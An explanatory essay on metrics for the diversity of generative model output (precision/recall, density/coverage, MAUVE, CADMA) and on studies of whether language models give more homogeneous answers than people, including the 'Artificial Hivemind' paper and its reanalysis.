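Now suppose the model draws 90% cats and 10% dogs. The common part can then have different mixtures. If it has the model's 90:10 mixture, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If it has the even mixture of the real images, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The full result is a curve of precision and recall pairs that runs between these two.

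Sajjadi and colleagues estimate the curve by sorting the embeddings of both sets into 20 clusters and comparing the share of each set in each cluster. Curves are awkward to put in a results table, though, and *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes that practitioners have preferred single values for precision and recall.

### Counting neighbours

Those single values usually come from the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which works as follows:

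1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated images. They used 50,000 of each and a classifier called VGG-16.
2. Draw a ball around each real point that reaches out to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. They recommend $k = 3$. Together, the balls approximate the region that real images occupy.
3. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. For recall, draw the balls around the generated points instead, and count the share of real points that fall inside at least one.

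In a small example, the data are points on a line, $k = 1$, and points on the edge of a ball count as inside. The real cats are at 1, 2 and 3, and the real dogs are at 11, 12 and 13. Each real ball has a radius of 1, so together the balls cover 0 to 4 and 10 to 14. A model produces six cats, at 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.1. All six lie between 0 and 4, so precision is 6/6 = 1. The balls around the generated points have a radius of 0.4 and together cover 0.7 to 3.5. The three real cats are inside this range and the three real dogs are not, so recall is correctly 3/6 = 0.5.

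Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on actual images using truncation, which restricts a generator's random inputs to improve quality at the expense of variety. With StyleGAN at full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell.

A single bad image can inflate recall. Suppose the model's sixth output is a meaningless blob at 20 instead of a cat at 3.1. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 2.7, so its ball has a radius of 17.3 and contains all three dogs. Recall rises from 0.5 to 1, although the model still can't generate a dog. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, a "generator" that outputs only the two training images that are furthest apart. The ball around each image reaches the other and contains practically everything else, so precision and recall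 are both 1.

The method also doesn't measure how common each kind of output is. If the sixth output is a real-looking dog at 12, recall is also 1, even though the other five outputs are cats. This is a serious limitation for studying homogeneity, because repetitive models often can produce the rarer ideas but do so infrequently.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, addressed the outlier problem by drawing balls only around real points. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated point. Density replaces precision, and counts how many real balls each generated point falls into. For $N$ real points $r_i$ with balls $B(r_i)$, and $M$ generated points $g_j$:

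$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } g_j \in B(r_i)\big], \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g_j \in B(r_i)\big]$$

In the example on the line, the four measures come out like this:

| Generated set | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cats | 1 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.5 |
| Five cats and a blob | 0.83 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
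| Five cats and a dog | 1 | 1 | 2.17 | 1 |

The blob no longer raises the score, because it lies outside every ball around a real sample. Density can exceed 1, which makes it hard to interpret. Coverage still does not reflect the imbalance in the last row, because the one generated dog lies in the balls around all three real dogs.

Naeem and colleagues also tested the measures on generated data drawn from the same distribution as the real data, where a good measure should be close to 1. With 64-dimensional Gaussian data, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Coverage has the advantage that its ideal value is known in advance. With large, equal samples, each of a real point's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball around a real point contains no generated points only if the point's $k$ nearest neighbours are all real,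 which happens with probability $1/2^k$. The expected coverage is therefore $1 - 1/2^k$, or about 0.97 for $k = 5$, whatever the data's distribution.

Another test started with ten equally common clusters and gradually shifted the generated points into one of them. Recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the generated points, but coverage fell steadily. With thousands of points, the shrinking clusters eventually have too few generated points to land in every real point's ball, so coverage responds to imbalance, but too weakly.

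### Text

The idea of precision and recall carries over to text. Sajjadi and colleagues tried their curves on sentences from five topics, and recall rose as they added topics to the set under test. The best-known measure designed for text is *MAUVE* (2021), which compares machine-written with human-written text. It sorts the embeddings of both into clusters, which gives a distribution $P$ over clusters for the human text and $Q$ for the model's. The divergence $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ would be infinite if the model never produced text from a cluster that people use, so MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two:

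$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ is large if the model produces text that people rarely write, and $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ is large if it misses text that people do write. Varying $\lambda$ traces out a curve. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (2019) had already shown that the definitions of Sajjadi's and Kynkäänniemi's teams are special cases of such curves. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve after rescaling, and it is 1 for a perfect match. Because MAUVE is a single number, a low score could mean bad writing or missing variety, as with FID.

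MAUVE also needs a large collection of comparable human text, which rarely exists for a single prompt. This is probably a major reason why studies of repetitive chat assistants mostly use scores that don't require human text for comparison.

### Sources of error

Like the Vendi Score, all of these measures depend on the embedding. Naeem and colleagues scored GAN images of handwritten digits that looked good. Density was 0.047 with a network trained on ImageNet photos and 0.491 with an untrained, randomly weighted network. For recordings of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with the trained network and 0.653 with the random one. These results suggest that networks trained on photos can be a poor guide to other kinds of data.

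FID scores can be misleading for photos too. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with human judgements. FID scores understated how realistic people found images from diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. The team recommended using embeddings from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, and many later studies have adopted them.

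Chance affects FID more than most papers acknowledge. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation between copies was 3.2 times that between sets from one copy, so the common practice of drawing more images from a single trained model misses most of the uncertainty. They suggest treating any FID difference below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting results from several training runs.

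Sample size is a related problem. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, computed the Vendi Score separately for real and generated images. They proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. On three collections of real photos, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which an exact calculation is practical. A fair comparison of the two scores therefore requires equal sample sizes.

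*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) traces a further problem with neighbour-based measures to "hubs". In spaces with many dimensions, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are not among the nearest neighbours of any. A generated hub can fall into the balls of many unrelated real points and inflate coverage. In one artificial test, the real and generated points did not overlap, yet every standard measure tested gave a score above zero in high dimensions. More data doesn't help, because hubs result from the shape of the distribution. The paper's correction repeatedly rescales the distances until all real points are equally far, on average, from their neighbours. With this correction, the scores in the artificial test stayed at zero.

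### Which uses survive?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the known failures into simple tests with fixed pass criteria and applied them to six pairs of measures. None came close to meeting all the criteria. Of the 30 criteria for diversity measures, coverage met 13 and Kynkäänniemi's recall met 9. All the measures failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when the many others were identical, and all of them changed with the size of the dataset, many even at around 10,000 points. No diversity measure met the main criterion in a test where one broad generated cluster stretched across two separate real ones.

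These tests use artificial data. Räisä and colleagues accept that a measure may well be useful without passing all of them, but argue that one that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That seems right to me as a default, meaning that whoever relies on the score should have to show that it works.

They advise using the measures only to rank models against each other, because none was fit for absolute statements such as "this model covers the data well". To detect missing or invented modes, they prefer a probabilistic variant of precision and recall, and Kynkäänniemi's precision. If the data contain outliers, they advise against Kynkäänniemi's precision and recall. Where several measures remain suitable, they recommend computing all of them to see whether the results agree.

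### Newer measures

Several teams have since tried to design scores that have an absolute meaning. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count the generated points in the ball around each real point, up to a maximum of $k$. With $k = 5$, a ball with one generated point now counts as one-fifth covered. They then calibrate the score so that 0.4 means the same coverage as a set with 40% good samples and 60% junk. The best generators they tested reached only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 but up to 1.0 on ImageNet. The top scores rose with the size of the training set, so they may not reflect the generators alone.

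*CADMA* (2026) pairs real and generated points one to one. Each generated point can be matched with only one real point whose ball contains it, and the score is the largest possible share of real points that can be matched this way. In the example with five cats and a dog, three real cats but only one real dog can be matched, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67, where recall and coverage were both 1. The difference between ordinary coverage and this score shows how much of the real data the model reaches but underrepresents. Unmatched generated points inside the real balls show what it overproduces. For a StyleGAN-XL model trained on CIFAR-10, these included red cars. The real images with no generated image nearby included roosters and old-style aircraft.

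In tests where the correct score was known, CADMA was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Part of this gap comes from how the tests defined the correct score, which fell as soon as a class became rarer. Recall, as Kynkäänniemi defined it, is meant to fall only when the class disappears. The tests' definition is stricter and more useful for judging homogeneity. CADMA still depends on the embedding and on the choice of $k$, and its developers have tested it mainly on images, so nobody yet knows how well it works for text.

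## Do language models repeat themselves and each other?

In the best-known study, Jiang and colleagues reported that single models repeat themselves and that different models repeat one another. They named the combination the Artificial Hivemind. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a reanalysis based partly on the original team's data. They got much the same result for single models but disputed what it means.

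### Requests from real chats

Earlier tests of repetition often used artificial tasks, such as asking for a random number or name. Jiang and colleagues wanted requests that people make in practice, so they used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept 37,426 harmless English messages of between 15 and 200 characters, all sent to GPT-4 models. They then used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to classify each message by whether it was a meaningful request and whether it allowed more than one good answer. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones.

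GPT-4o also sorted the open-ended queries into categories, and one query can belong to several. Creative content makes up 58.0% and brainstorming 15.2%. Human annotators agreed with 74.7% of the labels, so these shares are approximate.

The experiments on repetition used 100 of the open-ended queries, after people had checked that they were open-ended. The paper's examples of such queries range from "Name one meaning of life" and a request for a joke to a request to explain the uses of biofuels in two or three sentences. People answering the biofuel question would probably mention much the same uses, so similar answers from a model are less surprising there. Across 42 models, answers to the more open-ended prompts were only slightly more varied, with an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the less open-ended ones.

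### One model, fifty answers

Each model answered each of the 100 queries 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and query, the team averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of answers. They tested more than 70 models, and the main text covers 25 of the largest or strongest. For these 25, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-query combinations and 0.9 in 44%.

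The full results are a little less extreme. Across all the models, the average exceeded 0.8 in 70% of cases, because the smaller models repeated themselves less. The pattern is clear in Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that come in seven sizes:

| Parameters (billions) | Queries with an average similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 7 | 66% |
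| 14 | 69% |
| 32 | 80% |
| 72 | 74% |

Very small models often misunderstand a request or drift off topic, and embedding-based measures count the resulting answers as variety too. The larger models' less varied answers therefore don't show that they have fewer ideas. Jiang and colleagues didn't study the quality of the answers, so their data can't show how much of the smaller models' variety was worth having.

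Rewording a request while keeping its meaning had little effect on how similar the answers were. The team had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. Answers to the same version had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between answers to the original prompt and answers to its paraphrases. This suggests that users who rephrase a question to get a new idea will mostly get a similar answer, at least as measured by embeddings.

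Newer models look about as repetitive as the 25 models, which date from 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them newer than those 25, for metaphors about twelve topics. The similarity between answers from the same model averaged 0.805, and six topics had averages above 0.8. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

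### How similar are two different ideas?

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection, and all the pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. A similarity of 0.8 looks enormous by comparison partly because a random pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about oxygen in the atmosphere. Any writer who sticks to one subject will produce answers more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison, fewer than one random pair in a thousand reached 0.8.

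They argued for a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They used answers from 43 models, which the original team had shared with them, and identified different ideas in two ways. First, they clustered the embeddings of the answers to each of 50 prompts and paired answers from different clusters. This is slightly circular, because the same embeddings determine both the clusters and the similarities. So they also had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assign every answer to one core idea.

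The two methods agreed well, with median similarities of 0.72 and 0.70. The table compares these pairs with the original figures for answers from one model to one prompt. The original figures come from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers from one model | 81% | 61% |
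| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea, since a fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas also score that high. Much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same question in the same language, at a similar length and in a similar tone. These shared features don't explain all of it, because pairs of answers from one model passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

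That ratio is only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but the chart behind it appears to show averages per prompt, as in their main result, and averages vary less than individual pairs. The models' shared style may also have made the different ideas look more alike than they would in human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this for unrelated prompts and found that two answers from the same model were hardly more similar (0.111) than answers from two models (0.109). Style alone therefore adds almost nothing to the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, but it might add something when the topic is the same.

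Any such ratio is also limited in what it can show, because the comparison group leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and some writers in any real group will have the same idea. Answers from fifty people would probably also pass 0.8 more often than this comparison group does. The remaining effect therefore shows that a model's answers often share ideas, but not that they do so more often than people's answers would.

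A single similarity cut-off for all prompts is questionable because, with the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. A similarity of 0.85 between two different ideas would be very high for the first prompt but unusually low for the second.

### Do different models give the same answers?

The other half of the Hivemind claim, that different models give similar answers, is more surprising, because a person tired of one assistant's ideas can usually try another. Jiang and colleagues compared the 25 models two at a time and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. One of the closest pairs from different companies was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other was 0.81, compared with 0.88 for two answers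 from GPT-4o and 0.86 for two from DeepSeek-V3. Switching from one to the other therefore adds some variety, but not much.

Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors suggest a bigger gain in variety. Their figures for variety within models and in the whole pool imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between answers from different models, compared with 0.805 within a model. Part of the gap may come from format, since some models offered several metaphors to choose from while others gave one. Answers laid out so differently may have less similar embeddings even if both feature a river.

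The original study also found that different models used the same wording. When asked for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models gave the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

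These examples prove less than they seem to. The two models with the identical motto, qwen-max and qwen-plus, both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are hardly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues add that identical answers are common whenever a prompt strongly suggests a particular response. Many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, and advertising copy for phone cases may be nearly as predictable.

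Jiang and colleagues also tested whether they could tell the models apart by their answers. For each query, they pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. If each model's answers were distinctive, all 50 would come from one model. They came from about 8 models on average, and from more than 10 for some queries.

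Schaeffer and colleagues consider this the best-designed measurement in the paper, but they point out that it lacks the opposite reference point. Suppose all 25 models had the same output distribution, so that it was pure chance which model wrote which answer. The probability that a given model is missing from a selection of 50 answers would be

$$\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}} \approx 0.125$$

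and the expected number of models in the selection would be $25 \times (1 - 0.125) \approx 21.9$. They call this figure a heuristic, because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw. For models with identical distributions, however, it is exact, since the content of an answer would then give no clue about which model wrote it.

The observed count of 8 is well below 22, so the models are not interchangeable, but it is clearly above 1, so their most typical answers overlap. Judging whether 8 is high would require knowing what 25 people would score if each wrote 50 answers. The count also describes only the tightest cluster of answers. If one model gave 50 nearly identical answers, they could fill the whole selection and bring the count down to 1, no matter how similar the other 24 models were.

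### One river

Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors for time from the 25 models as points on a plane, and the plot made this the study's best-known example. Two groups stood out, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

Drawing such a plot requires reducing embeddings with hundreds of dimensions or more to two. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps only the two directions in which the points differ most. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to the answers from the 43 models, those two directions accounted for only 18% of the variation. Answers that differ in other ways can appear close together, so the plot isn't good evidence for the number of groups.

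Clustering the full embeddings doesn't settle the number of clusters either. On the same answers, three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters, and some of them returned exactly two with coarser settings. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly emphasise that nearly all reasonable settings give more than two, but a range from 4 to 42 mainly shows that "cluster" has no fixed meaning here.

Their stronger evidence comes from reading the answers. Claude Fable 5 went through both collections and recorded everything to which each answer compared time. An answer can count in several rows of this table:

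| Time is like | 15 mostly newer models (750 answers) | Original team's 43 models (2,150 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The river is by far the most common comparison in both collections, and the weaver is a small minority. Both also contain many rarer comparisons, with 37 different comparisons in total in the newer collection and 144 in the older one.

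The rare comparisons make the models' answers look more varied than they are. Most of the newer models' rare comparisons come from answers that list several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 never appear in an answer that gives only one. In the older collection, 66 of the 144 comparisons appear only in the 50 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model that responded with long brainstorming lists. Among answers with a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1% in the newer collection and 92.0% in the older one.

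On this point, the reanalysis corrects the original paper in a way that makes the example look less diverse, because the answers contain one popular idea rather than two. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim the answers are diverse, only that the two-cluster description is wrong.

Metaphors that share an image can express different ideas. The river metaphors in the newer collection express 49 distinct ideas about time, such as that nobody can hold on to a moment, and a typical answer expresses about four. Two river metaphors may therefore still offer a reader different ideas, but not different images.

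The labels seem reliable enough for the main conclusion. A second reader, also a language model, saw only the text and agreed with the labels on whether a river was present in 100 of 100 answers from the newer collection and 98 of 100 from the older one. People labelled only 15 answers by hand, as worked examples. The 43 models are a different group from the 25 in the published plot, so nobody has relabelled the exact answers it shows. With shares of 80% and 90%, neither issue seems likely to change which comparison ranks first.

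### Is time a typical topic?

A single prompt can't show how repetitive models are in general, and time, the least varied of the twelve topics within models, is an extreme choice. Claude Fable 5 also sorted 100 answers per topic, spread evenly over the 15 models, by their core idea. These are seven of the topics:

| Topic | Average similarity within a model | Share of the most common idea across models |
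|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.850 | 71.5% |
| Time | 0.854 | 68.0% |
| The Internet | 0.845 | 62.5% |
| Love | 0.769 | 41.0% |
| Hope | 0.839 | 24.0% |
| Food | 0.741 | 24.0% |
| Nature | 0.789 | 23.0% |

For most of the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for less than half of the answers. The answers about nature were much less repetitive than those about time, though almost a quarter of the 15 models' answers about nature still shared the same idea.

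One model's answers about hope are almost as similar to each other as its answers about time, yet no idea dominates across models. Each model may have its own favourite metaphor for hope. Another possibility is that the answers share phrasing and sentence structure but not ideas, which would also raise their cosine similarity. These two columns aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and consulting several assistants would be a good remedy only if the first one is.

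### Do automatic judges recognise equally good answers?

Infinity-Chat also contains 31,250 human judgements. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to 50 prompts, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, as one would expect when a question has many good answers.

The team then compared the average human rating with three kinds of automatic score: the probabilities that language models gave to the answers, the scores of reward models (the learned judges used in RLHF), and the verdicts of models prompted to act as graders. All three matched human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. The team worries that a judge may score one of two equally liked answers higher, and that a model trained on such scores would learn to prefer that answer for no good reason.

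Part of the weaker match is a statistical effect, though. When the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, chance accounts for more of the differences between their average human ratings, so even a good judge's scores would correlate less with those ratings. The finding is consistent with automatic judges scoring some equally good answers differently, but it doesn't show how large that bias is.

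### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues have revised their paper since October 2025 and now concede several of these points. Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version in which the answers about time "form just two primary clusters". In the revised version, Jiang and colleagues describe two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. They also state that the comparison with random pairs only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. They had concluded from the min-p experiment that the solution had to come from training, but they now call training one component among several and accept that changes at the time of use are important too. These revisions match the criticisms closely, although the paper doesn't cite the reanalysis and its limitations section still refers to a clear split between river and weaver.

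The revised paper makes the same central claim and raises the same concern that repeated exposure to similar answers will narrow how people think. In an announcement by the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, co-author Yulia Tsvetkov also warned of shared blind spots and correlated errors, with implications for fields such as science and medicine. The paper's experiments measure how similar the answers to open-ended requests are, but they don't test whether different models make the same mistakes.

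The announcement begins by suggesting that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. The worry about human creativity rests on this comparison between people and models, which neither team has measured. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a harmful hivemind remains unproven, but they don't claim that anyone has disproved it. They think the most valuable next experiment would be to collect human answers to the same prompts, with safeguards to ensure that people wrote them.

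## Are models less varied than people, and is this changing?

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to their prompts, and Schaeffer and colleagues set aside the few they collected. Other teams have used human answers from other sources, such as an older chat dataset and psychology experiments from before the rise of chatbots. In almost all of these comparisons, models' answers are more alike than people's, although the gap is smaller when the group of people is compared with several models rather than one. It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. One team reports that creative answers from different companies' models are converging, which is compatible with another team's finding that the range of facts in models' answers has grown.

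### Volunteers in 13 languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took their human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages by 13,500 volunteers. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three replies from different people. They then had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answer every prompt 50 times at the same temperature and top-p as Jiang and colleagues.

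| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The gap of 0.200 between the first and last rows is between one model and a group of people. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because most people hear from many other people but consult the same assistant repeatedly. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and it leaves a gap of 0.093. Using several models instead of one therefore closes about half of the gap in variety between models and people.

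Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than two people's. Each of the other eight pairs included one of two very small models, whose answers in languages other than English often became incoherent.

Basque was the only one of the 13 languages in which two people's answers were more alike than two models'. It was also one of the three languages into which the models translated worst. More generally, the better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled one another, relative to people's. The pattern held when Davey and colleagues left out cases in which a model often replied in the wrong language, so garbled output doesn't seem to explain it. They don't claim that being better at a language makes a model's answers more alike, and models that are good at a language may have had more training as assistants in it.

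An embedding model trained mostly on English might place texts in other languages too close together, so the team repeated the comparison within models using two more embedding models and one measure that needs no embedding. This measure divides the number of four-character sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Two answers from the same model scored 0.275 on average, compared with 0.133 for answers from two people, and the models scored higher in all 13 languages.

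The models' answers were also four times as long as the people's, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. When the team cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the scores barely changed (0.268 and 0.130). But this shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the people's, so the team was often comparing the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one. The team did not run any of these checks on the comparison between different models, which relies on a single embedding model.

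With only three human answers per prompt, the figure for each prompt is noisy, but this shouldn't bias the average over 390 prompts. A bigger problem is that volunteers differ in effort, formality and spelling, while assistants share a polished style. Two people could suggest the same thing in texts that look quite different. Runs of four characters and embeddings both pick up such differences, so neither measure shows whether the people had more ideas.

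### Naming a tree

Asking for a single word removes most of these differences in style. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and ran each prompt eight times. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, with a few adjustments for plurals and spelling variants.

Parikh scores each model by its answer-choice surprisal, which is high if the other models rarely give the same answers. For an answer $a$, it is

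$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $\text{count}(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers to the prompt. The added 1 keeps the score finite for a word that no other model used. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and ten different trees came up. "Oak" then has a surprisal of 0.09 bits, and a tree that came up once among the other models has a surprisal of 8.7 bits.

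A model's score is the average over all its answers, and each additional bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had the highest, at 5.30, and the next highest was 3.68.

Overall, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that don't give the most common answer also tend to give the same second choice. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard".

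Asking for a single word doesn't cause the favourites. When Parikh dropped that requirement and took the first answer in each longer reply, "oak" still made up 95% of the answers. Names of people were an exception, with the most common painter changing from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

For the comparison with people, Parikh used published norms for 20 of the categories. Participants in that research, US undergraduates around 2004, had listed as many examples of each category as they could, and Parikh counted only their first. The most common answer took an average of 69% among models and 36% among people, and models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. A few answers show how the two groups differ:

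| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (a tree) | 95% | 31% |
| Orange (a fruit) | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato (a vegetable) | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor (an occupation) | 32% | 33% |
| United States (a country) | 0.2% | 66% |

The last two rows are the exceptions. Most of the students named their own country, which a more international group would not have done.

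People and models had different tasks here, but this may make the models look more varied by comparison. Someone starting a long list probably begins with the most obvious example, which would make the students look less varied than if each had picked one word freely. Small changes in wording also matter. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" and 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone". Parikh therefore gave 44 of the models the norms' original wording for the six categories in which it differed from the census. The result for any single category is unreliable, but wording is unlikely to explain a difference in 18 of 20 categories.

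These figures still mix each model's own repetition with agreement between models. Parikh separated the two in 14 categories by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. Different models therefore agree with one another more than these students did.

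### Creativity tests, advice and schoolwork

Single-word tasks differ greatly from the requests that people worry about most. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) used three standard creativity tests, which fix the format of an answer but leave its content open. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork or a pair of pants. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind after the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

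Their main comparison involved seven models, each from a different developer, and 102 people. They measured variability as the average cosine distance between two respondents' answers, and originality by how far the words in a single respondent's answers were from the prompt or from one another:

| Test | Variability, models | Variability, people | Originality, models | Originality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
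| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

A single model's answers looked about as original as a single person's, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Someone who judges answers one at a time would miss this similarity.

Wenger and Kenett also tried to rule out differences in form as the explanation. They reworded the Alternative Uses prompt until the models' answers were about as short as people's, and in a stricter test they kept only one-word uses. Variability was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. That gap is still large, but it is half the original, so phrasing may have contributed more than they acknowledge. Telling the models to be imaginative and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their variability from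 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

The people in this study were paid online workers, some of whom may have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the remaining answers with ones that earlier researchers had collected in person, mostly before chatbots were common. The two sets of answers varied to a similar degree. Any chatbot answers that remained would make people look more alike, which would shrink the measured gap between people and models.

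Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, counted answers that a user would find usefully different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by asking whether someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100. The 20 models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, are now old. In ten answers to the same prompt, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76.

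Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves. They expected to be an unusually uniform group because they all work or study at one university, but their answers were more varied than those of most models. When three leading models were instead asked for all eight answers in one conversation, with a different answer each time, their answers were roughly as varied as the researchers'. The models could evidently give other answers, but rarely did unless the earlier ones were in the same conversation.

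More recent models also produced less varied work than professionals in one study. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They compared the models' mathematics problems with 1,477 from a published US curriculum, and the models' comments on essays with 3,021 by 61 experienced teachers. They first removed faulty outputs, such as unsolvable problems, and used samples of equal size. On average, the models' outputs had 78% higher Self-BLEU scores and 51% higher cosine similarities than the human work.

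In the essay comments, the similarity gap grew when the team replaced quotations and suggested wording with placeholders, so surface detail alone did not explain it. Requests for mechanical corrections appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and in a larger share of the models' comments.

The comparison is less fair for the mathematics problems, because curriculum writers plan a whole unit and can avoid repeating an exercise, whereas each request gave the model only a summary of the unit. The teachers' comments are the better baseline. For them, the similarity gap was smaller but still clear, at 27% to 50% depending on the model.

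### One person or many?

When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers that Zhang and colleagues published. The eight researchers each named a different car, but they point out that any one of them would probably name the same car every time. By that standard, a model that always recommends the RAV4 is no more repetitive than a person. The concern is that one model may be answering the question for millions of people.

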